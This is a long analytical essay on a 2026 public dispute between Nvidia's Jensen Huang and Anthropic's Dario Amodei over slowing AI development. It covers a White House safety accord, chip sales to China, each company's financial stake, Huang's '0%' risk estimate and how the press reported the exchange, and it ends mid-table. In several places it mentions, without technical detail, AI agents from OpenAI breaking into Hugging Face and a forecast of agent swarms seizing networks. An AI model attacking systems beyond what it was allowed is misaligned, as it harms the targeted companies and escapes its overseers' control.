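On 29 September, two weeks after the keynote, Huang's Nvidia and Amodei's Anthropic joined President Trump, who opposed a slowdown, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX also signed.

The commitments cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They include independent audits and protection against AI entering systems it was not supposed to (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

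That summary could almost describe Huang's speech. The Accord is voluntary, and its reported commitments contain no limit on the speed of progress. Amodei writes that it also advocated steps across the industry similar to his embedded evaluators. Each man could sign without giving up his main point, which probably helps explain why the White House got both signatures.

In December, all six companies accepted a 31 December deadline for hiring outside auditors and agreed to form internal safety teams by the same date, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have an agreed standard to audit against.

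Nvidia's acceptance is consistent with what Huang said about laws, because the company made a promise without Congress passing a law. If the audits work well, he could cite them as proof that the industry can improve its safety without legislation.

The pledge fits less well with Huang's advice that companies should decide for themselves. Nvidia accepted outside auditors, common minimum standards and deadlines from a government task force. The pressure came from the White House, and none of the reports describes customers demanding any of these measures. Still, Nvidia's signature is weak evidence that Huang changed his mind. A company may sign a president's pledge because it believes in the contents, or because refusing would be awkward and signing has few drawbacks.

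A company that misses the December deadline will break a voluntary commitment without breaking the law. The White House was considering whether to turn the Accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, Nvidia will be subject to the kind of new rules that Huang said at Dreamforce nobody needed, although the company has already accepted their terms.

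## Huang on China and the risk of catastrophe

Huang made much of his case against a slowdown in interviews and at other conferences, where he said that predictions of catastrophe have no scientific basis, that the people who make them have ulterior motives, and that alarm about AI could weaken America's competitive position. President Trump added that the alarm could help China. Going by 정's summary, Huang used none of these arguments at Dreamforce, where his reasons were about testing, the market, and having both speed and safety.

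### Criticism before September 2026

Huang had been criticising Amodei by name for more than a year. At a press briefing in Paris in June 2025, he responded to Amodei's prediction that AI could automate up to half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Nolan (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* that Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. Huang accused Amodei of believing that AI is so scary, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this and that he wanted a national transparency standard that would also cover Anthropic.

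Anthropic's answer is fairly convincing. The law Amodei proposed in November 2026 would apply to Anthropic but not to most other companies, so it seems poorly suited to securing a monopoly. It could still burden a newcomer approaching the frontier.

Huang also argued in Paris that safe development has to be done in the open, and that nobody should "do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe". He probably meant open models and open research, but the remark is also a good argument for embedded evaluators. It is hard to reconcile with his later view that each company can decide for itself when its product is safe.

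In January 2026 Huang criticized "doomerism", the belief that AI will probably end in disaster. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026) quotes Business Insider's report of a podcast in which he complained that 90 percent of the messaging was about the end of the world. He thought this was "scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer". That could be true of some investors, but OpenAI and Anthropic both put more money and staff into safety after the incidents of summer 2026.

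He has also argued that the dangerous kind of AI is out of reach. TechRadar's *'Don't be a doomer'* reports his view that nobody currently has "any reasonable ability to create god AI", meaning a system that fully understands human language, among other things. This is a reason to doubt the most extreme predictions, but it needs rechecking whenever AI improves. It also does not cover lesser disasters, which would not require such a system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far less capable than the AI he describes.

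Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, reported in May that Huang blamed overconfident chief executives for apocalyptic warnings that could cause shortages of critical workers. The reasoning is that young people will not train for a profession they expect AI to take over. False forecasts of job losses could certainly do this damage, but showing that the forecasts are false would not show that developers can control their agents.

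By July he was telling Axios (2026) that the end of humanity was "complete nonsense" and that Washington should stop letting "science fiction" influence policy. He worried that an overreaction would slow AI adoption and weaken America's competitive edge. But Amodei's proposal would slow the improvement of frontier models, and businesses could keep adopting existing ones.

On 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay, Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products (Axios, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). "What better way to create demand than to create a problem," he said (Scribner, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, 2026). A company inventing a danger would be unlikely to choose one in which its own agents were the culprits, as OpenAI's were, although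 security companies do profit from fear.

### The call from President Trump

Huang was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 14 September, the day before Dreamforce, when Trump called him. Huang put the president on speaker, and Trump said that robots and AI would not be taking over and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

Trump then said the pushback against AI was "playing right into the hands" of people who did not want to see it happen, and that these could be political people or "could also be China". The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026), a Bloomberg report, summarises this as a claim that the slowdown is politically motivated or a Chinese scheme. Trump's quoted words are a little milder, since people can play into China's hands without knowing it.

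Huang's own remarks at the summit, during the call and apart from it, were more careful than Trump's:

| | Trump | Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Fears of an AI takeover | A hoax | Predictions of the end of the world are "not grounded in science" |
| People who give warnings | They may be helping political people or China | Companies should take whistleblowers seriously |
| Slowing down | Opposed the push for it | A company should pause or pace its work if it feels out of control |
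| The prize | AI is "the oil of the next 20, 25 years", and data centres make states rich | "Everybody wins in the AI race of America", including every industry and state |

The whistleblower Huang meant was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Huang praised Coxon's "great courage", so he probably did not share Trump's view that the people giving the warnings were spreading a hoax.

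Reports differ on how far Huang agreed with the president. According to The Straits Times, he agreed and said that Trump had seen through the complexities of the issue. Stanciuc (2026), in The Next Web's *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*, also reports that he agreed. Four days later, in the same outlet, Dina (2026) pointed out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang never adopted the word "hoax". Both accounts can be right, because Huang could have backed Trump's general position without repeating his words, particularly with the president on the line and an audience listening.

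Trump made the claim about China. Huang's reported agreement may have covered it, but he does not mention China in any of his quoted remarks at the summit, and he described a race in which every American company and state would benefit.

### Whether a slowdown would help China

The argument about China is probably the most common objection to a slowdown. Chinese developers will catch up if only American developers slow down. Amodei accepts this. He writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and in his September essay he promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead.

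The best Chinese models trail the best public American ones by only months. American developers also have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead may be longer, but few people would put it at several years.

Suppose Chinese developers, at their present speed, would need six months to reach today's American level. If American developers halved their speed, they would make six months' worth of progress over the next year while the Chinese made twelve, and the American lead would be gone. By then, the slowdown would have delayed the American frontier by six months.

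More generally, let L be the lead in months, and let a and c be the American and Chinese speeds as fractions of their present speeds. If c is greater than a, China catches up after L / (c − a) months. By then the slowdown has added (1 − a) × L / (c − a) months for safety work. If China does not slow down at all, c is 1 and the time added is L months, however much the United States slows down.

| American speed | Chinese speed | China draws level after | Time gained by then |
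|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100% | 24 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 100% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 75% | 24 months | 12 months |
| 50% | 50% | Never | 6 months for each year of slowdown |

If only America slows down, it can therefore delay by six months at most before losing a six-month lead. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and keeping the lead for that long would require China to slow down as well, either by agreement or because it lacks the chips to go faster.

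In his November essay, Amodei describes the third step of his plan as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", the rules that limit which chips American companies may sell there. He also welcomes a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House took steps to set up with China when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September. Weeks earlier, Trump had said that China might be behind the worry about AI safety.

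The two halves of Amodei's plan partly conflict. China has less reason to trust a partner that is trying to keep it behind, and an agreement to slow down would preserve that disadvantage. But a government that is short of chips gives up less by agreeing to slow down, and the controls give America something to offer in return. Verifying an agreement would still be difficult.

The calculation leaves out how an American slowdown would affect Chinese developers, which favours slowing down. They learn from American research and models, so they would probably slow down too, though nobody knows by how much. If they lost a quarter of their speed, America could gain a year instead of six months, even without an agreement.

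So the objection is good against a long slowdown by America alone, but much weaker against a short one that uses up part of the lead or a longer one that China joins.

### Selling chips to China

Huang wants to sell more chips to China, which would speed up China's AI development. Anyone who opposes an American slowdown because China might catch up should worry about those sales for the same reason.

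In a written statement to two House committees on 1 December, Huang defended letting American companies compete in China within national-security limits, as Curi (2026) reports in *Willful blindness*. He argued that shutting American suppliers out of China could help the Chinese company Huawei grow and spread Chinese technological influence. He also accepted that national security must determine which sales the government allows.

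This argument is about a different race, over whose hardware the world's AI will run on. It is reasonable on its own terms, because a large protected home market would give Huawei money and practice. But Huawei would need years to benefit fully from Nvidia's absence, whereas a Chinese developer can use an Nvidia chip to train a better model within months. The direct effect of selling chips therefore almost certainly matters more over the 6 to 12 months of Amodei's forecast, though Huang could well be right over ten years.

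Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, reached the opposite conclusion from Huang on trade with China. Opening a hearing on 3 December, he described AI as a race that America must not lose (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If advanced chips were going to China, he said, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wants to rein in AI development and also to keep the chips from China. Controls on chip exports therefore have support from people who disagree about the slowdown.

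Chinese developers may be getting around the export controls. Scott cited reports that smugglers were diverting chips to Chinese-owned companies, and that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. If the reports are right, Chinese developers already have more computing power than the export figures indicate, and the controls may slow them less than Amodei would like.

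Huang has changed his position on smuggling. In 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In December, under oath, he said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). This is a press release from the committee's Republican majority, which was unhappy with his answers.

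The lawmakers were particularly interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. The House Foreign Affairs Committee complained that Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made. He testified that Nvidia's general counsel was responsible for such checks and said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. In September, he had told other companies to rely on their own confidence in their products, but a chief executive's confidence may depend on details he has never seen, because the head of a company as big as Nvidia cannot know every account.

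Lawmakers at the hearings also wanted to know whether Huang's extramarital affair with a former Megaspeed executive had compromised national security. Huang, who had resigned in November after acknowledging the affair, denied sharing confidential information. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, at Trump's urging according to Curi. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia’s Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move*, reports that the board had consulted senior levels of the US government and was confident that his return posed no national security risk. These events have no bearing on whether a slowdown is wise, but they help explain why Huang's best-known statements at the end of the year were about China and his own conduct rather than the pace of AI.

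### The "0%" estimate

CBS News published an excerpt of its interview with Huang on 18 September, three days after Dreamforce, and broadcast the whole interview on 20 September. Huang said in the interview that there was "a 0% chance" that the world would end in 2030. Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that he called predictions of an AI catastrophe by then irresponsible. But he also said that concerns about AI safety were legitimate.

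Taken literally, a probability of zero is an extraordinary claim, because no evidence can ever change it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows why. For a hypothesis H and new evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

If P(H) is zero, the right-hand side is also zero, so no amount of evidence can change the estimate. By contrast, someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 should move to about 2 percent after seeing something 20 times as likely if H is true as if it is false.

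Huang was talking to a television audience and probably meant that the risk was too small to worry about. But even a very small probability can matter when the outcome is this bad. Rounded to a whole number, "0%" covers anything below 0.5 percent. With a world population of 8 billion, a 0.5 percent chance of everyone dying amounts to 40 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance amounts to 80,000. Whether to spend money on prevention depends on which of these numbers is closer to the truth, and "0%" doesn't distinguish between them.

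Published estimates are mostly higher. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events.

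The superforecasters' estimate rounds to zero, which gives Huang's number some support. His deadline was also much earlier. A researcher could accept a 5 percent long-run risk and still think the world is almost certain to survive until 2030. But both groups answered before AI agents could do a day's work or attack another company.

These estimates are informed judgements, because humanity has no past extinctions to count. Huang has a point that confident predictions of doom are not grounded in science, but neither is his estimate of zero. Dina notes that the AI laboratories publish risk estimates and capability thresholds instead of using that figure. Amodei writes that people can never reduce the risks "to precisely zero" but can make them "very small" with the right choices.

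Huang's estimate gives his case limited support because it covers only whether the world survives to 2030. The world would survive the botnet attack that Amodei feared in September, so a person can accept the estimate and still want a slowdown.

Huang also told CBS that the people spreading fear were the people building AI, which made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He said he did not know what the reasons were. A less sinister explanation is that someone can think a technology is dangerous and still prefer to build it carefully rather than leave it to others. Amodei has given this explanation for years, and it makes sense, though it may be self-serving.

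Huang did suggest one motive, telling viewers to read between the lines. He said the companies did not really want new rules and were hoping "to be relieved of the laws we do have". Part of this is fair, since Amodei's second step could well need an exemption from competition law. But before Huang gave the interview, Amodei had called for new legal duties that Anthropic would also have to meet. In June he called for mandatory testing, and on 12 September he called for compulsory evaluators.

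### Whether Huang's view hardened

Dina presents the CBS interview as a change of mind. In this account, Huang had said weeks earlier that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control, a position close to Amodei's, but now he wanted the industry to go as fast as it could. The headline dates the earlier remark to August.

The dates are wrong. Huang made that remark at the All-In Summit on 14 September, and CBS published its excerpt four days later. He gave both pieces of advice in a single answer at Dreamforce, between those two dates.

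Huang had also rejected the idea of catastrophe before. In December 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that an AI doomsday was "never going to happen", according to TweakTown's *AI doomsday is never going to happen*. His phrase in July, "complete nonsense", was about as strong. If anything, the CBS estimate was narrower than these earlier claims, because it only covered the period up to 2030.

Huang had not dropped his condition either. Dina was working from the excerpt, as the article acknowledges. In the interview as Hong reports it, Huang said that the industry could not compromise safety, and added, "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should." That is still a limit on speed, though a vaguer one than telling a company to pause when it loses control.

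Huang's opinion therefore seems to have stayed much the same from late 2025 to September 2026. He thought the end of the world was out of the question, ordinary safety was important, and each company should hold back when it had a problem of its own. But he became more hostile towards the people giving warnings. On 14 September he praised a whistleblower's courage, and within days he was accusing AI leaders of ulterior motives. This hostility was only partly new, since he had made similar accusations against Amodei in Paris. His different responses also fit a distinction between an employee who quits to raise an alarm and a chief executive who raises one while continuing to build the technology.

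## What Nvidia and Anthropic stand to gain

Huang told a television audience that the people warning about AI must have ulterior motives. His own company has an obvious interest in whether AI development slows down. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103 percent from a year earlier. Sales to data centres, where companies train and run AI models, made up about 93 percent of it, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

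Three weeks before Dreamforce, when Nvidia reported $96.2 billion for the previous quarter, Huang said that "compute is revenue". He meant that AI companies can now turn computing power directly into sales. Nvidia's own revenue comes from selling that computing power.

### Nvidia's stake in speed

Nvidia depends on a small number of buyers. In its filing for the quarter to July, Nvidia (2026) attributed just over half of its revenue to hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud services. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026) reports that three direct customers accounted for 16, 15 and 13 percent of revenue in the first half of the financial year. Nvidia does not name them, and some direct customers build servers for other companies, so the figures don't show who uses the chips. Less than 1 percent of data centre revenue came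 from China, where more sales might have reduced Nvidia's dependence on these buyers.

It is less clear that Amodei's proposal would hurt Nvidia. Pacing would not stop training, and businesses would still need chips to run the models they already have. Nvidia also can't make enough chips to meet demand. It told analysts on a call in August that its customers' forecasts pointed to growth "doubling next year", but that it expected to grow by only about 70 percent because supply was limited. If customers want twice as much as this year and Nvidia can deliver 1.7 times as much, customers could cut their orders by 15 percent before Nvidia lost a sale.

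A long slowdown would be more dangerous for Nvidia, because it has promised to buy supplies far in advance. These commitments rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). The goods Nvidia sold in the October quarter cost it about $29 billion. At that rate the commitments would last more than three years, so they make sense only if demand keeps growing quickly.

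Nvidia has also become a large investor in its customers. It spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in nine months, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). It has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed" because a downturn would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its shares in AI companies.

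Nvidia took on a third exposure in August, when it agreed to cover part of OpenAI's lease and power payments for data centres in Ohio, up to $105 billion in total, if OpenAI fails to pay. OpenAI is to lease the data centres for 20 years and fill them almost exclusively with Nvidia's hardware. The guarantee takes effect in stages, probably from 2028, and shrinks as OpenAI pays. Nvidia will probably never owe close to the full amount, but it now has a direct interest in OpenAI growing fast enough to make the payments.

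Nvidia's investment in Anthropic complicates a simple account of Huang's motives. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). Microsoft runs Claude on Nvidia's hardware, so some of Nvidia's money is likely to come back as chip sales. Investors call such deals circular and worry that they make demand look stronger than it is.

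At Dreamforce, Huang was disagreeing with the head of a company in which Nvidia had invested. If pacing did protect Anthropic from competitors, Nvidia would share in the profits. But an investment of $10 billion equals only about nine days of Nvidia's data centre revenue. Even if the shares are now worth several times what it paid, chip sales matter much more to Nvidia.

By November, Nvidia had also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July, according to an automated summary of a company filing (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). If the purchase goes through, Nvidia would bear the costs of another such attack. Before the agreement, its financial interest in AI safety was mostly indirect.

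### Koa and Salesforce's interests

Huang was at Dreamforce partly to promote Koa, a Salesforce model that helps AI agents carry out tasks involving customer records. Albertson reports that Salesforce built Koa on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Salesforce trained Koa on a large set of artificial data based on nearly 30 years of experience with customers' systems.

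Nvidia gains from Koa even if it earns nothing from the model itself. It believes that demand for open models promotes the use of its products, and it warned investors in its July filing that sales could suffer if developers ran those models mainly on competitors' chips. It also said that any regulation limiting its ability to support other companies' models could materially affect its business. Nvidia had therefore disclosed that some new rules could cost it money before Huang told the Dreamforce audience that no new rules were needed.

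Salesforce also sells products that use Claude, so Benioff had commercial reasons to keep both guests happy. Its investment arm, Salesforce Ventures, invested in Anthropic's May 2023 funding round. If Salesforce kept those shares, it had a financial interest in Anthropic's success when Benioff interviewed Amodei.

None of this gives Salesforce a clear reason to prefer one side. It wants AI agents that are good enough to sell, but Koa is a specialised model and does not need to be at the frontier. A slower frontier might even help Salesforce, because customers would have less reason to think next year's general model could replace its software.

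### The case against Amodei's motives

Anthropic has at least as much at stake in the argument as Nvidia. In September it was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO). Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race, had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was advertising a potential market of more than $30 trillion. He thinks Amodei is genuinely concerned, but "not worried enough to delay going public," and that his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions.

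That is a fair observation about Amodei's priorities, though it is weak evidence about the size of the risk. Amodei could also answer that a careful company needs money to stay at the frontier, which is true but would justify almost any commercial decision.

Karpf's main complaint is that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. A law requiring every developer to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses would cost its rivals more than it would cost Anthropic. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) calls pacing a moat, a barrier that protects an established company from competitors, and argues that audits and reporting rules favour companies with many lawyers and good government contacts. Huang made a cruder version of this charge in 2025, when he accused Amodei of wanting Anthropic to be the only company building AI.

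Whether pacing would protect Anthropic depends on the type of limit. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival:

| Rule | What happens to Anthropic's three-month lead |
|---|---|
| Every developer improves its models at half the present speed | The rival needs six months to reach Anthropic's present level, so the lead doubles in calendar time |
| No developer may pass a certain capability until safety improves, and Anthropic is already there | The rival catches up in three months, and the lead disappears |

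Amodei's November proposal includes a speed limit, which would slow everyone and could help the leader, and a ban on training above certain capability levels, which would stop the leader first. The charge that everything in the plan favours Anthropic is therefore too strong, at least for the November version, which Karpf and Trent had not seen when they wrote.

Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. He writes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator earning a fifth of that for similar work would be tempted to apply for a job there and might go easy on a future employer. But if Anthropic's backers paid evaluators as much as the company pays its employees, the evaluators would depend on those backers. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company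 collapsed in 2001.

This is one of the best objections to Amodei's first step, and it doesn't depend on his motives. A government could reduce the problem by paying evaluators well, with money from a levy on all frontier developers, and by making evaluators wait a year or two before joining a company they had inspected.

Karpf would rather have the government use the powers it already has. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Like Huang's position, this requires no new law, but Karpf wants regulators to enforce existing law aggressively, while Huang trusts companies to decide for themselves under it.

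### What Anthropic did without its rivals

The usual reply to these charges is that Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Even Trent concedes that this step needs no permission from competitors or Beijing. It is also somewhat risky for a company about to sell shares, because the evaluators may publish something that frightens investors.

But the evaluators are a small burden on Anthropic compared with a slowdown, and its record on more demanding promises is mixed. In February, Trent writes, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause under certain conditions, arguing that less careful developers would take the lead if it slowed down alone. In November it delayed its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, even though it was acting alone. The delay is better evidence of sincerity than the evaluators, because a company that cared only about winning would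 be unlikely to give its rivals that time.

A cynic could answer that caution is good marketing, since Anthropic's shares rose on the news. The rise could also mean that investors reward a company for being careful, as Huang says markets do.

### Burry's four objections

Michael Burry, the investor who became famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 financial crisis, called the support for a slowdown "self-serving". Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes a summary of his four objections:

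1. Large language models are not artificial general intelligence (AGI), so there is nothing meaningful to slow down.
2. Fast competition benefits established companies.
3. Warnings of danger work as hype before an IPO.
4. The call for a slowdown could hide the fact that growth is already slowing, as the companies postpone their IPOs.

The point about AGI is weak, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need general intelligence to do it.

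Burry's claim about competition, at least as summarised, weakens his own conclusion. If established companies gain from speed, then the slowdown Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for would cost them money. His case would be stronger if he argued, as Trent does, that a slowdown protects the leaders.

Hype is the most plausible of the four. A company that says its product could threaten civilisation is also saying that the product is very powerful, and investors may hear mainly the second part. But the IPO can't explain why Amodei began giving warnings. Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI chief, complained in September that in 2019 Amodei had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release openly. LeCun was mocking Amodei, and it is a reasonable criticism of his judgement, since GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless. It is also evidence that Amodei was worried two years before Anthropic existed.

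Burry's suspicion about slowing growth can be checked. If he meant the technology, METR's November figures count against him, because they show AI models improving faster than in earlier years. If he meant sales, Nvidia's revenue suggests that AI companies were still buying a great deal of hardware, though they could have been spending investors' money rather than their own earnings. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts would be better evidence.

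Burry is not neutral either. About two weeks later, he said he was rooting for a market crash to stop both companies' IPOs, according to TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026).

### What a motive can show

Huang's company profits from fast AI development, and Amodei's might profit from some kinds of slowdown. A motive isn't enough to refute a claim, or the cases for and against a slowdown would both be false. It does help in deciding how much to trust someone who gives no other evidence.

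Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a product is safe, and then asks one of two experts. The first has no financial interest in the answer, while the second earns money if people believe the product is safe.

| | Expert with no interest | Expert who profits from "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of saying "safe" if it is safe | 90% | 98% |
| Chance of saying "safe" if it is unsafe | 20% | 80% |
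| Listener's belief that it is safe after hearing "safe" | 82% | 55% |
| Listener's belief that it is unsafe after hearing "unsafe" | 89% | 91% |

The second expert's reassurance is very weak evidence, because the expert would probably have given it whether or not the product was safe. It raises the listener's confidence that the product is safe only from 50 to 55 percent. But if the same expert says the product is unsafe, the listener should take the warning very seriously, because the expert loses money by giving it.

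By this reasoning, Huang's advice that a company should pause if it loses control deserves more weight than his advice to run, because a customer that pauses may buy fewer chips. Amodei's admission that Anthropic's models had caused incidents of their own also deserves more weight than his praise for the company's safety culture.

Huang claims that the market already gives companies enough reason to be careful. His word alone should persuade nobody, because he runs Nvidia and new laws could slow its customers down. But people can check the claim against evidence that doesn't depend on his financial interests. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra gives the claim some support. The attack on Hugging Face counts against it, because customers had no say over an unreleased prototype.

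Amodei's forecast that a swarm of agents might seize control of the internet is harder to check. Part of it doesn't depend on his word, because outside investigators confirmed what the agents did to Hugging Face, but the time frame and the estimate of the damage are his own judgement. He has seen models that outsiders have not, so his judgement is worth hearing, but it should be discounted because he was also about to sell shares in the company that made them. Anthropic could make the forecast more convincing by letting outside evaluators test how well a swarm of its best agents can take over and hold a simulated network, and by publishing the results even if the swarm fails.

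## How the press reported the exchange

Most people who know about the exchange at Dreamforce read about it rather than watching the keynote. Within two days, the press had variously reported that Huang and Amodei had clashed, that both had called for safety, and that AI's leaders had agreed not to slow down.

Several outlets described the exchange as a conflict. Stanciuc wrote for The Next Web that Huang "splits with Amodei", and Kelly, in ITPro, called AI safety a "battleground". Abril's report for the Guardian, which the Irish Examiner also carried, contrasted a slowdown with acceleration. Gonzalez (2026) described "a growing rift in the industry" in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*, an article for the news site Semafor. But the French trade publication LeMagIT reported in *Dreamforce 2026* (2026) that the industry's leaders had rejected a slowdown together.

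| Report | Main idea of the headline | Quotation or detail it featured | What a reader could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abril, the Guardian | Amodei wants a slowdown and Huang wants acceleration | "Run as fast as you can" | Huang's release rule, which is in the article but not the headline |
| Stanciuc, The Next Web | Huang splits with Amodei | "We don't need any new laws" | How much the two men agree on testing |
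| Kelly, ITPro | AI safety is a battleground | Amodei's call for transparency and common standards | Huang and Amodei never debated each other |
| ABC7 San Francisco | AI leaders call for safety and debate regulation | Huang's "don't release it" | Amodei's wish for a slowdown, and Huang's advice to run |
| Newtalk, from Central News Agency | Huang thinks speed and safety can go together | Huang's answer at length | Amodei's essay |
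| 정, iNews24 | Controlling the pace versus solving the problem with technology | Amodei's remark that pacing is not a halt | Huang's advice to run, and his condition |
| LeMagIT | Slowing AI is not on the agenda | The leaders' preference for self-regulation | Altman's call for regulation a week earlier |
| Gonzalez, Semafor | Tech leaders oppose each other on a slowdown | Altman's call for regulation and a deal with China | Slowing AI and regulating it are separate disputes |

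Other outlets gave the dispute less prominence. Albertson presented the guests mainly as evidence of Salesforce's ambition to build its own AI platform. ABC7 San Francisco ended its report with Benioff's prediction that the coming share offerings of OpenAI and Anthropic would be another gold rush for the city, worth more than $10 billion to its economy.

### The stage and the essay

ABC7 San Francisco never mentions that Amodei wanted to slow AI down, and Newtalk mentions only that the American technology industry disagreed about it. These omissions are partly understandable, because Amodei was milder on stage than in his essay. According to the Guardian's report, which Slashdot quotes at length, he said Anthropic was "going to have a dialogue with the rest of the industry" about the later steps of his plan. Those steps include limits on the rate of progress, and a reporter who knew this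 from the essay would have heard Huang rejecting them. A reporter who relied only on the stage remarks could fairly write that everybody wanted safety.

LeMagIT departed furthest from the written record. It reported that the leaders had "unanimously" rejected a slowdown, then added that Amodei had left the possibility slightly open. These statements are consistent only if pacing does not count as slowing down, but Amodei had written three days earlier that "we must slow the pace". LeMagIT also listed Altman among those who preferred self-regulation to any legal constraint. But Gonzalez reports that Altman had called for American regulation and an agreement between Washington and Beijing the week before.

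Still, LeMagIT's scepticism has some merit. Amodei's only firm commitment at that point was to admit embedded evaluators, which does not delay anything.

Gonzalez's headline is about a slowdown, but the first sentence is about regulation. A government could require safety tests without slowing anyone down, and companies could agree to slow down without a new law, so someone could support one and oppose the other. Straight after mentioning the "growing rift", Gonzalez also reports that OpenAI was collaborating with Anthropic and Google. Kelly's subheading described an "impasse", which usually means stalled negotiations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the fiercest competitors in AI, were negotiating, but Huang and Amodei had not been.

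정's headline is probably the fairest of the eight, because it presents two remedies for a problem that both men take seriously. But it makes the remedies look like alternatives, when Amodei wants to slow down mainly to leave time for technical work on safety.

### Who supported Amodei's essay

CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026) reported Altman's and Elon Musk's support by about noon, California time, on the day Amodei published the essay. Slashdot quotes Musk's post on X as "Dario is right", which could refer to the danger, the evaluators or the limits on progress.

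Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was a little more guarded, writing on X that the essay "points towards the right path forward". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed broader testing by outsiders in an internal memo that Business Insider obtained, and warned that companies must take the time to make the technology safe. His endorsement supports Amodei's evaluators, but his warning is also consistent with Huang's advice that companies wait until they are confident.

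Altman had been moving towards pacing AI development since the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying on a podcast in July, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". He wanted to give society time to "harden around some of these new capability levels".

Altman's reason differs from that of Amodei, who wants the time mainly for alignment. Altman's purpose would be largely met if banks and hospitals patched their systems and trained their staff, even if nobody had learned how to align the models. A slowdown that satisfied Altman could therefore end too early for Amodei.

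The supporters also wanted different things from governments. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* compares what three of them had proposed by July:

| | Existing body it resembles | How it would restrain developers |
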